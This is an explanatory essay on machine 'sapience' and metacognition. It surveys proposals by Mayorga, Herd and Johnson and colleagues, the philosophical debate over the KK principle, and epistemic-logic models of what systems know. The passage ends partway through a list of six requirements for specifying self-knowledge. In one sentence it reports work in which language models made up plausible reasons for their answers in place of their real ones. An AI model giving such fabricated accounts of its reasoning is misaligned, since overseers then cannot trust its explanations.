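# Machines that know they know: sapience as a design target, and how metacognition in AI can be specified and measured

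## What is being proposed, and who has proposed it?

Some researchers in artificial intelligence use "sapience" to mean that a machine knows things about the world and also knows how far that knowledge reaches and how much of it to trust. Others call roughly the same property wisdom or metacognition. Since around 2000, several researchers have proposed it as a design target separate from getting more answers right. At least one has described it as a threshold to worry about.

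Suppose two machines answer the same 100 medical questions and each gets 80 right. The first gives all its answers in the same tone. The second marks 25 of its answers as doubtful, and those 25 include 18 of its 20 mistakes. A doctor using the first machine has to check every answer or accept that one in five is wrong without knowing which. A doctor using the second can check the 25 doubtful answers and rely on the other 75, of which two are wrong.

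*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) gives a small example in which this difference changes what a machine does next. The machine has to find the lowest-cost of three routes across a network. Each link is marked with three numbers that the machine can see, and the link's cost is a weighted sum of them. The machine cannot see the weights, so it can learn a link's cost only by crossing the link or by inference. On the first trip it takes the middle route, which has the fewest links. The total cost is 13, and the machine observes that a link marked (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and a link marked (1, 0, 0) costs 1.

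An ordinary learner now fits weights to these observations. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 fit perfectly and put both untried routes at 14. That is correct for the bottom route, but the top route really costs 12. The learner can't tell that the data determine the first estimate while the second is a guess, so it takes the middle route forever. The learner that Li and colleagues recommend works out which costs the observations determine. A link marked (0, 1, 1) must cost 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the weights are, because (0, 1, 1) is (1, 1, 1) minus (1, 0, 0), and this fixes the bottom route at 14. The top route contains links marked (0, 0, 1), which no combination of the observed links can produce, so their cost is still unknown. The learner provisionally assumes they cost 0, tries that route, and finds the lowest-cost path.

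### Second-order knowledge and metacognition

Knowing the boiling point of water is first-order knowledge, because it is about the world. Knowing that one knows it is second-order knowledge, and so is knowing that one doesn't know what the boiling point would be on top of Everest. Some writers use "sapience" to mean a property that involves a good deal of second-order knowledge. Sapience in this sense differs from sentience, the capacity to feel, which comes up mostly when people ask whether a machine could deserve moral concern. The definitions don't settle whether a machine could have either without the other.

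Psychologists study the human version as metacognition, a person's assessment and regulation of their own thinking. The developmental psychologist John Flavell set out the field in a 1979 article. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) gave the idea a structure that AI researchers still borrow. They split the mind into an object level, where remembering and reasoning happen, and a meta-level, which holds a working model of the object level. The object level has no model of the meta-level. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level, and control is the flow of information down to start, continue or stop something at the object level. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring and control to listening and speaking through a telephone handset.

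A meta-level needs monitoring to get information about what it is controlling, and it needs control to act on that information. When the two are connected, inaccurate monitoring leads to poor control. Nelson and another psychologist, Leonesio, told college students to keep studying each item on a list until they were sure they would get it completely right on a recall test. The students then recalled 49% of the items. This suggests that they stopped when they felt ready and that the feeling was wrong. However, they had only one turn with each item, and Nelson and Narens thought that motivation deserved more study as a possible cause.

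Most recent proposals concern large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to produce more text. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model takes in the user's prompt, generates one token (a word or part of a word), adds it to the text, and runs again to get the next. Such a system can express confidence in more than one way. If a user asks how sure it is, it will write a figure such as "90%", which it generates by the same process as the answer. An engineer can instead read off the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer, or put the same question to it ten times and count how often the same answer comes back. None of these is enough on its own to establish second-order knowledge, since a model might write "90%"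 after everything, or give the same wrong answer all ten times.

### The proposals

René Mayorga, an engineer at the University of Regina in Canada, was an early user of the word "sapience" for machines. Mayorga (2003), in *Towards computational sapience (wisdom)*, offered a framework meant to establish the new disciplines of computational sapience, sapient decision and control, and sapient systems. They were to grow out of existing methods, in particular soft computing, a family of techniques such as neural networks and fuzzy logic that tolerate imprecision. Mayorga and Perlovsky (2008) then edited *Toward Artificial Sapience*, a collection of sixteen chapters that the publisher presented as the first book on its subject. It opens with philosophical, historical and semiotic accounts of what a wise system should be like, then moves on to mathematics and engineering. Its summary describes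 the attempt to emulate human wisdom as a step in the right direction, but also raises the question of whether it is "warranted" at all.

Noriega's *Sapients in a Sandbox* gives a working definition of a sapient system, adapted from Mayorga's earlier writing. Such a system is a computational entity that interacts with its surroundings, learns and adapts, creates knowledge and produces sound judgement. The definition does not require the system to know anything about its own knowledge. A fuller version groups the necessary abilities under competence, social behaviour, survival and insight. Only insight, which includes deliberating and validating, comes close to metacognition.

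Noriega suggests starting with "simple-minded" agents, whose defects the designer knows in advance, and running them in a controlled environment where the designer can observe every action, measure the results and change the rules. This is a sensible way to build something modest, but it requires only the designer, not the agents themselves, to know what each agent can and cannot do.

Seth Herd (2023) wrote in *Sapience, understanding, and “AGI”* that the term "artificial general intelligence" had become muddled. It once meant a system that could teach itself anything, but people had begun to use it for any system that did many things well, whether or not it had goals or awareness of its situation. Herd proposed "artificial sapience" for the narrower and more dangerous kind of system.

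Herd's argument starts by treating understanding as an activity. Someone who has just heard about the platypus, and wonders whether they understand what it is, will test themselves. They picture the animal and notice that they don't know whether it is huge or small, or whether it still exists. They imagine it laying eggs, which clashes with what they know about furry animals. When a test fails, they ask a question or change an assumption, then try again. People do this for a purpose, even if only curiosity, so Herd thinks active understanding brings some degree of agency with it. The same procedure works on any subject, including a system's own thinking and its place in the world. A machine capable of it could examine how it reasons, improve its methods and develop abilities nobody gave it.

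Herd expected capabilities to jump once machines acquired this skill, and thought it would be fairly easy to add. The language models of 2023 already seemed to have the ingredients, since they could simulate a situation in words and judge whether statements were consistent. They lacked something to organise those abilities, and Herd thought a scripted sequence of prompts might be enough, perhaps with GPT-5 or GPT-6, which did not yet exist. Herd acknowledged that these were guesses and was unsure even of the term. One reader replied that no new term was needed, only more care in describing what people do and what machines do. Herd answered that the worry was about future systems with their own goals, not systems that answer questions about how to reach someone else's goals.

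Johnson and colleagues want machines built to have what they call wisdom. The eleven authors are mostly psychologists and computer scientists, and include Yoshua Bengio and Melanie Mitchell. They define wisdom as the set of strategies that people use for intractable problems. Whereas enough calculation will find the correct answer to some problems, intractable ones involve values that share no common scale, outcomes that nobody can list, or situations too far from anything in past experience. The strategies come in two layers.

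One example from Johnson and colleagues is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist puzzled by a patient's symptoms. She has several object-level strategies, meaning strategies that yield a candidate answer. She can run a risk-scoring algorithm, follow the rule of thumb "trust your judgment", or follow the rival rule "trust knowledgeable experts". These may disagree, and none includes a way to settle the disagreement. For that she needs metacognitive strategies, which manage the others. She recognises that she does not understand the symptoms, turns to a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better, considers whether anything unusual about this patient limits the value of the colleague's knowledge, and then adopts the colleague's view. In general, Johnson and colleagues assign metacognitive strategies three tasks: getting the inputs a strategy needs, choosing between conflicting strategies,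 and checking whether the result is plausible.

Daphne's first step is second-order knowledge in the simplest sense, and the later steps go well beyond it. Johnson and colleagues distinguish metacognition that checks one's memory or reasoning on a task with a right answer from metacognition that weighs several people's perspectives and interests against each other. They care most about the second kind and think current AI is especially weak at it. They add that most psychological accounts of wisdom also include concern for other people, which self-monitoring would not supply. So a machine could know its own limits very well and still not be wise in their sense.

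They expect wise machines to be better in four respects:

- **Robustness.** A machine that checks its own methods would give more consistent answers, look for bias in the data it learned from, and lower its confidence in unfamiliar situations.
- **Explainability.** Justifying a decision takes some account of how one arrived at it.
- **Cooperation.** Working with others means judging whom to believe and what they are able to do.
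- **Safety.** A machine that can anticipate its own failures is less likely to fail people who rely on it.

All four benefits are predictions based largely on an analogy with people. The researchers themselves consider the explanation benefit the least certain. They cite work in which models made up plausible reasons for their answers instead of reporting the real ones, and they acknowledge that people may often do the same. They also leave open whether a machine's wisdom would resemble ours, since people use metacognition largely to save limited mental effort, and a machine may have much more computation available.

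A more limited proposal appeared in January 2026. In Stuff (2026), a colleague of Charles Courchaine, Hefei Qiu and Joshua Iacoboni described the group's mathematical framework for letting a language model assess its confidence, detect its own confusion and decide when to think harder about a problem. These functions are monitoring and control much as Nelson and Narens described them, and the group does not claim that they amount to wisdom. Johnson and colleagues regard work on confidence as the easier part of the subject, with well-developed methods, but too narrow to capture what a wise person does.

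Much of the disagreement between Herd and Johnson and colleagues is about which other abilities come with self-knowledge. Herd suspects that self-awareness, goal-seeking and self-teaching are so closely related that it would be hard to build a general intelligence with only some of them. The case for intellectually humble machines is easier to make if a machine can have humility without the other abilities. Knowing when to call a colleague does not obviously require self-teaching, but a machine that looks for gaps in its knowledge and then fills them has begun to teach itself.

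### Machines that "know that they know"

The phrase has a longer and more scattered history. In a 1949 lecture, the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet from emotions it felt, and "not only write it but know that it had written it". Alan Turing quoted and answered the passage the next year, and Anneborg (2020) discusses it again in *Computing Machinery and Knowledge*. Jefferson meant this requirement as an objection, but by 2002 something similar had become a funding goal. DARPA (2002), the US military's research agency, announced an initiative for computers with "facilities for self-awareness" that would "literally be systems that know what they're doing".

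Li and colleagues come closest to the phrase "know they know". They write that their learner "now knows that it knows all the costs" once it has tried the top route and can work out every cost in the network. In 2014, the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming used almost the same expression in Scientific American's *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?* to describe Watson, the IBM computer that beat two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson rated its confidence in each answer and used the rating to decide whether to press the buzzer. Fleming wrote that Watson "knew that it knew" sooner than its opponents did.

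The proposal has several sources that call for different things, and none of these is its founding text. Jefferson set a standard that he thought machines would not meet, DARPA solicited research, and Li and colleagues proved results about learning algorithms.

Fleming and Anneborg disagree about what the property is. Fleming credits Watson with it for calculating a number. Anneborg follows the philosopher Ernest Sosa, for whom knowing something fully includes reflecting competently on one's own judgement. By this standard, a self-driving car that drives better than its owner still falls short, because it sets off when a passenger tells it to without considering whether it is wise to drive that night. Anneborg suspects that the car lacks consciousness, but also suggests calling the reflective part wisdom, so that machines can be said to have knowledge without it.

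It is also unclear how anyone would detect it. The two machines with 80 right answers each would look the same on any test that counts only right answers. Researchers who study animals have a similar problem and cannot rely on verbal reports. The psychologist David Smith trained a dolphin called Natua to press one lever for a high sound and another for a low one, then added a third lever that brought on an easier trial. Natua learned to use it when the sounds were hard to tell apart. Fleming, in Scientific American, does not think such results show that animals have metacognition, since an implicit feeling of uncertainty might produce the same behaviour without conscious self-knowledge.

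Johnson and colleagues expect a machine with this property to fail less often and cooperate better. Herd expects it to be able to teach itself whatever it finds it does not know.

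## What is it to know that one knows?

The KK principle, which philosophers have defended in some form since antiquity, holds that whoever knows something also knows that they know it. It is written Kp → KKp for every proposition p, where K means "one knows that". If the principle is true, anyone who builds a machine that knows things has also built one that knows that it knows them. If it is false, even a very good reasoner can know something without knowing that it knows it.

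Das and Salow illustrate the KK principle's appeal in *Transparency and the KK Principle*. Someone who says "it is raining, but I take no stance on whether I know that it is" seems to undercut their own statement. But if KK fails, a perfectly coherent person could sometimes be in that position.

The principle that whoever knows something also knows that they know it is too strong if taken literally. A toddler can know that the dog is in the garden without having the concept of knowledge, and so without knowing that they know it. Most defenders therefore prefer a weaker version, in which whoever knows something is at least in a position to know that they know it.

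### Hintikka's defence

The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka defended KK in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), which contained one of the first formal logics of knowledge. The book's arguments are hard to follow, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* reconstructs them using a clarification Hintikka published in 1970.

Hintikka had in mind a demanding kind of knowledge that requires conclusive evidence. Evidence for p is conclusive if, once a person has it, no further inquiry could give them a reason to stop believing p. If a person's evidence leaves open the possibility that they don't know p, further inquiry might reveal that they don't. This would be a reason to stop believing p, since people shouldn't believe what they don't know. Conclusive evidence therefore has to rule out that possibility, and a person who has it can know that they know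 p.

This establishes KK only for the demanding kind of knowledge, which Hintikka did not recommend. Evidence that nothing could overturn would make further inquiry pointless, and Hintikka agreed with Karl Popper that philosophers and scientists should keep inquiring. Many philosophers had still used the demanding concept, and Hintikka thought KK helped to show what was wrong with it.

Whether ordinary knowledge satisfies KK, the principle that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it, depends largely on what turns a true belief into knowledge. Internalists think it is something a person can find by introspection and reflection, such as having good reasons, and they tend to accept KK. Externalists think it may be a fact the person has no access to. Alvin Goldman, for example, held that knowledge is roughly true belief that comes from a reliable process, and a person may have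 no idea how reliable their own processes are. If Goldman is right, a machine could know a great deal just because its training had made it reliable, even if nothing inside it represented how reliable it was.

### Knowledge as ruling out possibilities

Logicians usually model knowledge with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. The worlds a person can't rule out are those in which everything they know is true, and the person knows p if p is true in all of these worlds.

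"Possible for all one knows" is a relation between worlds, and principles about knowledge correspond to features of the relation. Nobody can know a falsehood, so every world is possible from itself. KK corresponds to transitivity: if world x is possible from world w, and world y is possible from x, then y is possible from w.

To prove this, first suppose that the relation is transitive and that a person in w knows p. Let x be any world possible from w. Every world possible from x is also possible from w, so p is true in all of them, and the person knows p in x too. Since this holds for every x possible from w, the person knows in w that they know p. Now suppose that transitivity fails, so that x is possible from w and y is possible from x, but y is not possible from w. Let p be the proposition that is true in exactly the worlds possible from w. The person knows p in w. But p is false in y,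 so they don't know p in x. In w they can't rule out x, so they don't know that they know p.

There is good reason to expect such failures. In *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry*, Timothy Williamson describes a long line of people, ordered from tallest to shortest and seen from a distance. An observer can't see any difference in height between neighbours but can easily see that the first person is taller than the last. So the line must include three people, A, B and C, where A looks the same height as B, and B the same height as C, but A looks taller than C. If worlds differ by steps too small for a person to detect, "possible for all one knows" may fail to be transitive for the same reason.

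The model unrealistically assumes that the person knows everything that follows from what they know, which logicians call logical omniscience. Williamson doesn't think this assumption helps the defender of KK, because if an ideally logical person can know something without knowing that they know it, ordinary people are unlikely to do better.

Under a companion principle, negative introspection, someone who doesn't know p knows that they don't know it (¬Kp → K¬Kp). In the model, this requires that whenever x and y are both possible from w, y is also possible from x. Then if a person doesn't know p in w because p is false in a possible world y, y is also possible from every world they can't rule out in w.

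Ordinary mistakes make negative introspection much less plausible than KK. Suppose a traveller is sure that the last train leaves at midnight, but it leaves at eleven. She doesn't know that it leaves at midnight, because it doesn't, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know. For all she can tell, the timetable is as she remembers it. Similarly, Williamson argues that the victim of a perfect illusion can't rule out being in the normal world, whereas a person in the normal world knows things that rule out the illusion. Negative introspection would exclude this asymmetry. Williamson adds that someone could learn from a reliable witness that they violate the principle, without learning for which propositions.

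For a machine that answers questions, this failure may matter more than a failure of KK. The medical machine that gave all 100 of its answers in the same tone did harm because it did not mark its 20 mistakes as doubtful.

### Williamson's argument against KK

Williamson's best-known argument appeared in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). A Mr Magoo looks out of his window at a distant tree that is 666 inches tall. He can't judge its height to the inch, but he can see that it isn't 60 inches tall or 6,000. Sharon and Spectre (2008), in *Mr. Magoo’s Mistake*, lay out the argument, which combines five assumptions:

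1. For every relevant whole number i, Magoo knows that if he knows the tree is not i inches tall, then it is not i + 1 inches tall.
2. Magoo knows whatever follows logically from things he knows.
3. Whatever Magoo knows is true.
4. Magoo knows that the tree is not 3 inches tall.
5. If Magoo knows something, he knows that he knows it (KK).

The first assumption expresses a margin for error. Magoo can't distinguish heights one inch apart by sight, so if the tree were i + 1 inches tall, he couldn't tell by looking that it was not i inches tall. He is aware of this limitation, so he knows that any height he can rule out is more than an inch from the real one.

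Magoo knows that the tree is not 3 inches tall. By KK, he knows that he knows this. He can infer from this and his knowledge of the margin that the tree is not 4 inches tall, so he knows that too. By KK again, he knows that he knows it, so he can rule out 5 inches in the same way. After 663 rounds he "knows" that the tree is not 666 inches tall, which is false. At least one assumption must be false, and Williamson thinks KK is the least plausible of them.

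A temperature sensor shows the same failure with simpler arithmetic. Suppose the sensor knows a claim exactly when the claim is true at every temperature within 1 degree of the actual one. It then knows "the temperature is below 25" only when the actual temperature is below 24, since otherwise a temperature within 1 degree would be 25 or higher. The same test applies to the claim "the sensor knows that the temperature is below 25", because whether that claim is true also depends only on the temperature. It is true below 24, so the temperature must be below 23 for the sensor to know that it knows.

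| True temperature | Is it below 25? | Does the sensor know that it is? | Does the sensor know whether it knows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 23.5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 24.5 | Yes | No | No |
| 25.5 | No | No | Yes |

At 23.5, the sensor can't rule out any temperature between 22.5 and 24.5. These are all below 25, so it knows that the temperature is below 25. But it can't rule out 24.5, where it would not know this, so it doesn't know that it knows. At 24.5, negative introspection fails instead, because the sensor doesn't know that the temperature is below 25 and can't tell that it doesn't know.

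Assuming that KK holds for this sensor leads to a contradiction. At 20 degrees the sensor knows that the temperature is below 25. By KK it would also know that it knows this, which requires it to know at 21 degrees that the temperature is below 25. The same reasoning applies at each further degree, so at 25 degrees the sensor would know that the temperature is below 25, which is false.

The sensor needs another degree of margin for each further level of knowledge. At 20.5 degrees, it knows that it knows that it knows that it knows, but it does not reach the next level.

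Williamson's later paper argues that the failure of KK doesn't depend on the simplicity of this example. It considers an observer looking at an unmarked clock with a single hand, who can see roughly but not exactly where the hand points. Williamson allows the worlds to differ in other ways, including in how good the observer's eyesight is and whether it is better near some hours than others, as long as the model as a whole favours no position of the hand. He also assumes that if the observer can't rule out one position, they can't rule out another that is closer to the actual position and differs only by rotation. Suppose that "possible for all one knows" is transitive, as KK requires. If the observer can't rule out a small rotation of the hand, then they can't rule out any position, because a chain of small rotations leads all the way round the circle. The observer must therefore either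 see the exact position or be unable to rule out any position, and neither is true of a person looking at a clock.

### Which assumption to give up

Defenders of KK mostly attack the margin for error, though they disagree about what is wrong with it.

Sharon and Spectre think that Williamson states the first assumption too broadly. If it covered all of Magoo's knowledge, he could never learn the tree's height, even with a tape measure. If the tree is 101 inches tall and Magoo measures it, he knows that it is not 100 inches tall, although the difference is only an inch. So the assumption should cover only what Magoo knows just by looking. He can see that the tree is not 3 inches tall and infer that it is not 4 inches tall. But because he knows the second fact partly by inference, he can't combine it with the assumption to rule out 5 inches. The chain stops after one step, so the argument doesn't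 refute KK.

Cohen (2023), in *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle*, reaches the same conclusion by analogy. Aya, a teacher, tells her students that there will be no quiz on Monday. Her colleague Bob, who hasn't spoken to her, adds that if they know from what Aya told them that there is no quiz on some day, there won't be one on the next day either. The students can rule out Tuesday, but they can't use Bob's information again to rule out Wednesday, because what they know about Tuesday doesn't come from Aya alone. Cohen grants that inferred knowledge may also have a margin for error, but it needn't be the same one, and nobody has shown that a series of different margins would lead to a contradiction.

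This is a good reply to the argument about Magoo, but it doesn't work for the sensor. Magoo can reason about his own eyesight, so he has knowledge that doesn't come from his eyes alone. The sensor has only one way of knowing, and its margin applies to every claim, including claims about what it knows. The question for a defender of KK is whether any real knowers are like the sensor.

Two of the main recent defenders of KK, Robert Stalnaker in *Luminosity and the KK thesis* (2015) and Daniel Greco in *Could KK Be OK?* (2014), draw on the idea that knowledge is a matter of carrying information. Roughly, an observer's state carries the information that p if, under normal conditions, nobody is in that state unless p is true. Suppose a thermometer reads 23, and under normal conditions this happens only when the temperature is between 22 and 24. Someone who relies on the reading then knows that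 the temperature is in that range. The reading also carries the information that they know it, because the link between the reading and the range is part of what is normal, so KK holds. The margin for error principle fails at the edges of the range, because if the temperature is exactly 24, the person still knows that it is not 24.1.

Williamson objects that what is normal may not be normally normal. Soon after women got the vote, it was normal for them to vote, but it was not yet normal for this to be normal. If normality doesn't iterate, the argument that knowledge iterates breaks down. Greco himself defends only a qualified version of KK, which holds within any one context but can fail across contexts. This fits the common observation that asking someone "but do you know that you know?" tends to raise the standard they have to meet, so they may hesitate over the second question without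 having been wrong about the first.

Das and Salow start from how people find out what they know. Someone packing for a holiday wonders whether to take an address book for writing postcards. They go through their friends, recall where each lives, and conclude that they know all the addresses. They have answered a question about their own mind by thinking about their friends, in effect following the rule "if p, believe that you know that p". Das and Salow count someone as following this rule only when they apply it to something they know, so the resulting belief is always true.

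The result might still be true by luck, however. In their version of the tree case, Magoo could easily make the same judgement about a tree up to 5 inches shorter. Looking at a 100-inch tree, he knows that it is at least 95 inches tall. If the tree had been 98 inches tall, he could easily have formed the same belief, but he would have known only that it was at least 93 inches tall. So he could easily have been wrong in believing that he knew it was at least 95. Many philosophers think that knowledge has to be safe, meaning that the person could not easily have been wrong, and by that test Magoo doesn't know that he knows.

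Das and Salow reject this last step. They point out that safety concerns only errors that a person could have made on the same basis. If I learn that someone is at the door by hearing the bell, it doesn't matter that a neighbour might have told me so falsely. In the 98-inch case Magoo applies the rule to something he doesn't know, so he is only trying to follow it. If following the rule and merely trying to follow it are different bases, the nearby error doesn't count, and his actual belief is safe. Whether his belief is safe therefore depends on how finely one divides up bases. Williamson replies that "has the same basis as" is a transitive relation, so in the clock case either all positions of the hand provide the same basis or no two of them do. A sensible standard would group a belief with one formed after the hand had moved 1 degree, but not with one formed after it had moved 180.

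Berker (2008), in *Luminosity Regained*, challenges the step from safety to the margin for error in a broader argument from Williamson's book, which concludes that there is hardly any condition people can always tell they are in. In Williamson's example, a person feels freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon, paying attention throughout. Williamson argues that if they know at one moment that they feel cold, they must still feel cold a millisecond later, since otherwise their belief would have been too close to error. Berker answers that only a nearby false belief makes a belief unsafe. If the person stops believing that they feel cold exactly when they stop feeling cold, there is no false belief nearby, and they can know that they feel cold for as long as they do. Williamson has to assume that feeling and belief are not so closely tied, which his opponents deny.

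Amia Srinivasan's *Are We Luminous* defends Williamson by basing the margin for error on an empirical assumption about how human dispositions shape human beliefs. If that is the right basis, the result could be different for a machine, because its designers have some control over how its self-reports follow its states. But Berker's point supports KK less well than it supports the parallel claim about feelings, because people often believe that they know things they don't, while perhaps nobody can believe that they are in pain without being in pain.

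These replies make KK defensible for a reasoner who can draw inferences about its own sources of knowledge, or on a theory that makes knowledge depend on the knower's state, but they don't show that real reasoners can tell which of their beliefs are knowledge when they are near the limits of their abilities.

### What a thermostat knows

Computer scientists adopted the possible-worlds model to define what the components of a system know. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995), by Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi, describes a system as a set of possible histories. At each moment in a history, every component has a local state, which contains all the information it has at that moment. The component knows p if p is true whenever it is in that same local state, in any possible history.

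Here, an observer ascribes the knowledge from outside. Suppose one computer sends a bit to another over an unreliable line and keeps sending it until an acknowledgement comes back. A programmer can then say that the sender knows that the receiver knows the bit. Neither computer has to represent anything about knowledge for this to be true, and the description helps the programmer work out whether the sender can safely stop.

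In this model KK is true of everything. Being in the same state is a transitive relation, so the earlier proof applies. The relation is also symmetric, which makes negative introspection true as well. Take a thermostat with two states that is "on" only when the room is below 20 degrees. Whenever it is on, it knows that the room is below 20. Because it knows this at every moment when it is on, it also knows that it knows, and so on without end. If the room is sometimes above 15 degrees when the thermostat is on, then it doesn't know that the room is below 15, and it knows that it doesn't know.

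When an observer ascribes knowledge in this way, every thermostat satisfies KK, so KK in this sense can't be a design target. It also doesn't distinguish the two medical machines, since both satisfy it perfectly.

Suppose the sensor's reading is never more than 1 degree out. At a reading of 23.5, the true temperature is between 22.5 and 24.5, so the sensor knows that the temperature is below 25. It also knows that it knows this, because anything in the same state has the same reading. This self-knowledge comes from the new model's assumption that the sensor knows its own reading exactly, which closes the gap in the earlier table without any change to the device.

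Williamson criticises the same assumption in Stalnaker and Greco's approach. A person's total state carries exact information about their blood pressure, but they still have to measure it. Similarly, suppose that a second circuit in a machine has to decide whether the sensor knows that the temperature is below 25, which is true when the reading is below 24. If the circuit can read the sensor only to within half a degree, it can be sure only when the reading is below 23.5, so the sensor can again know without the circuit being able to tell that it knows. In Nelson and Narens's terms for people, the information has to reach the meta-level through monitoring, which has errors of its own.

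### Knowledge that a machine can compute

Fagin and colleagues knew that their basic definition ignores computation. Under it, every machine is logically omniscient. Even a thermostat counts as knowing that 8,051 is 83 times 97, because this is true in every possible history. They describe ways to define a narrower kind of knowledge.

One approach uses explicit knowledge. For each state, the modeller specifies which claims the machine is aware of, and the machine explicitly knows p if it knows p in the original sense and is aware of p. KK now fails if the machine is aware of the claim "the room is below 20" but not of "I know that the room is below 20". This gives the right result for the thermostat, but only because the modeller chose the list of claims.

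Algorithmic knowledge is defined by a procedure that the machine runs. The procedure takes a claim, consults the machine's local data, and returns "yes", "no" or "don't know". The machine algorithmically knows a claim p if the procedure returns "yes" for p. The procedure is sound if it returns "yes" only when the machine knows p in the original sense, and "no" only when it does not. A machine with a factoring program and a time limit may return "don't know" for a claim about the factors of a very long number, even though the factors follow from arithmetic alone. A thermostat has no such procedure, so it has no algorithmic knowledge.

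Whether KK holds is now a question about the program. A machine might answer "yes" to "is the room below 20?" and "don't know" to "do you know that the room is below 20?", because nobody wrote the part that would handle the second question. A programmer could fill this gap with one line of code: whenever the answer to p is "yes", also answer "yes" to "do you know p?". This is close to the rule that Das and Salow describe, and if the procedure for p is sound, the new answers are correct too. (A machine that tried to prove the soundness of its own procedure would run into limits from mathematical logic.)

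If the procedure is not sound, the extra line adds a false claim of knowledge to every wrong answer. With that line, the medical machine that answers everything in the same tone would claim to know all 100 of its answers, and 20 of those claims would be false. The machine would satisfy KK, but a doctor would be no better off. The second-order answer is useful only if it depends on something that differs between the machine's good answers and its bad ones.

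The other medical machine, which marked 25 answers as doubtful, fails both principles if its right answers count as knowledge. Seven of the doubtful answers were right, so it knew seven things without recognising that it knew them. It also left two wrong answers unmarked, failing to recognise that it didn't know them. The doctor would still want this machine. Its self-knowledge is a matter of degree, and a yes-or-no principle such as KK doesn't account for the 18 mistakes it caught. Counting levels of knowing that one knows, as with the sensor, wouldn't help either, since the doctor has no use for a fourth level. The doctor would benefit from a machine that was better at the first level, separating right answers from wrong ones.

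A machine's separation of what it knows from what it doesn't also has to be available to whatever chooses its next action. Das and Salow mention a person who can dial a friend's number without thinking but can't recall the digits in any other way. That person in some sense knows the number, but can't use that knowledge to work out that it contains two sixes. Partly because of such cases, they restrict their version of KK to knowledge that a person can use in reasoning. A machine could likewise have an internal signal that differs between its right and wrong answers, but not use that signal to choose its next action. An observer with full access to the machine might then predict its mistakes very well, while the machine went on making them. So a specification should state how accurately the machine has to separate what it knows from what it doesn't, how much computation it may use to do this,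 and which of its decisions have to depend on the result.

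## How could the property be written down as a specification?

"The machine knows what it knows" is too vague to be a specification, because engineers could claim that very different machines meet it, and an inspector would have no basis for rejecting any of them. One machine might attach a confidence figure to each answer. Another might check its work and correct mistakes, and a third might ask for help when a method stops working.

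Researchers don't agree on a definition either. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, reviewed the research on large language models in July and found no clear definition of metacognition and no consensus on how to use the word. Three of the definitions they collected are:

- Wenjun Li and colleagues define metacognition as the ability to evaluate one's competence from internal representations.
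- Haolang Lu and colleagues define "metacognitive confidence" as a model's internal belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true.
- Brendan Fleig-Goldstein defines "meta-reflection" as the capacity to keep up performance by changing strategy when the constraints of a task change, and requires observable signs of the change.

A model that is certain Sydney is the capital of Australia has metacognitive confidence in Lu's sense, though most people would call this a failure of self-knowledge. A chess program that switches to a shallower search when its clock runs low comes close to meeting Fleig-Goldstein's definition. But it can do this just by reading the clock, without evaluating its own competence as Li's definition requires. Other researchers use "metacognition" for any case in which a model reviews and revises its output. Liu and colleagues reasonably include all of these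 uses in their survey, so some of the studies they cite for and against metacognition in language models may not disagree, because they measure different things.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) deals with the loose usage by applying the same three questions to every finding. They cover what the model monitors, what the evidence for that is, and whether the result controls what the model does next. These questions are a good starting point, but they leave out the required level of accuracy.

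### Google DeepMind's framework

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide general intelligence into ten faculties, one of which is metacognition. They then divide metacognition into three parts, adding self-knowledge to the monitoring and control of Nelson and Narens's scheme:

- **Knowledge** is what a system knows about itself in general, including its limitations, how it learns, what its memory contains and how it tends to behave.
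- **Monitoring** includes estimating whether an answer is right, judging how well learning is going, noticing errors, and recalling where a piece of information came from.
- **Control** includes correcting an error and no longer studying what it has already learned well.

A medical machine might know that it is weak on tropical diseases, notice that its current diagnosis is shaky, and ask for another blood test. Treating self-knowledge as a separate part of metacognition helps describe a common failure, in which a system knows its general weakness but doesn't notice that it applies to the present case. Burnell and colleagues remark that self-knowledge could count as a special case of knowledge about the world. A machine could, after all, learn about its weaknesses by reading its own documentation.

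One proposal is to test each faculty in three stages. First, the system attempts many tasks, each aimed at a specific ability. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty, an independent party should audit them, and the testers should keep the questions private so that the system can't have seen them in training. Next, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education attempts the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the testers draw up a profile showing the percentage of these adults that the system outperforms in each faculty.

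Many of the tasks needed to measure metacognition did not exist yet. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) listed it among the five abilities with the largest gap in available tests, and announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for designing new tests.

The framework would be hard to use as a specification without changes. It ranks machines against people, who often misjudge themselves, so a machine could be better than most adults at estimating its own chance of being right and still be too unreliable for a doctor to use.

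Burnell and colleagues also measure what a system accomplishes and deliberately ignore how. They would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, so a separate program that checked a model's answers would count towards the system's metacognition. They acknowledge that this can make it unclear what a test measures. For example, if a system can search the internet, a test of its memory for historical events becomes a test of how well it searches.

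### Six requirements

None of these works contains the following list, which draws on all of them. It splits "the machine knows what it knows" into six requirements, and a machine can meet some of them without meeting the others:

1. The machine's confidence matches its success rate.
2. Its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.
3. Its confidence is about this machine, and not about how hard the questions are in general.
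4. The internal state that it reports is what causes the report.
5. Its confidence changes what it does.
6. All of this still holds in unfamiliar domains.

A machine is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A machine that gets 80 of 100 medical questions right and attaches "80%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated on those questions, but its confidence doesn't help a doctor decide which answers to check. It lacks metacognitive sensitivity, the ability to separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

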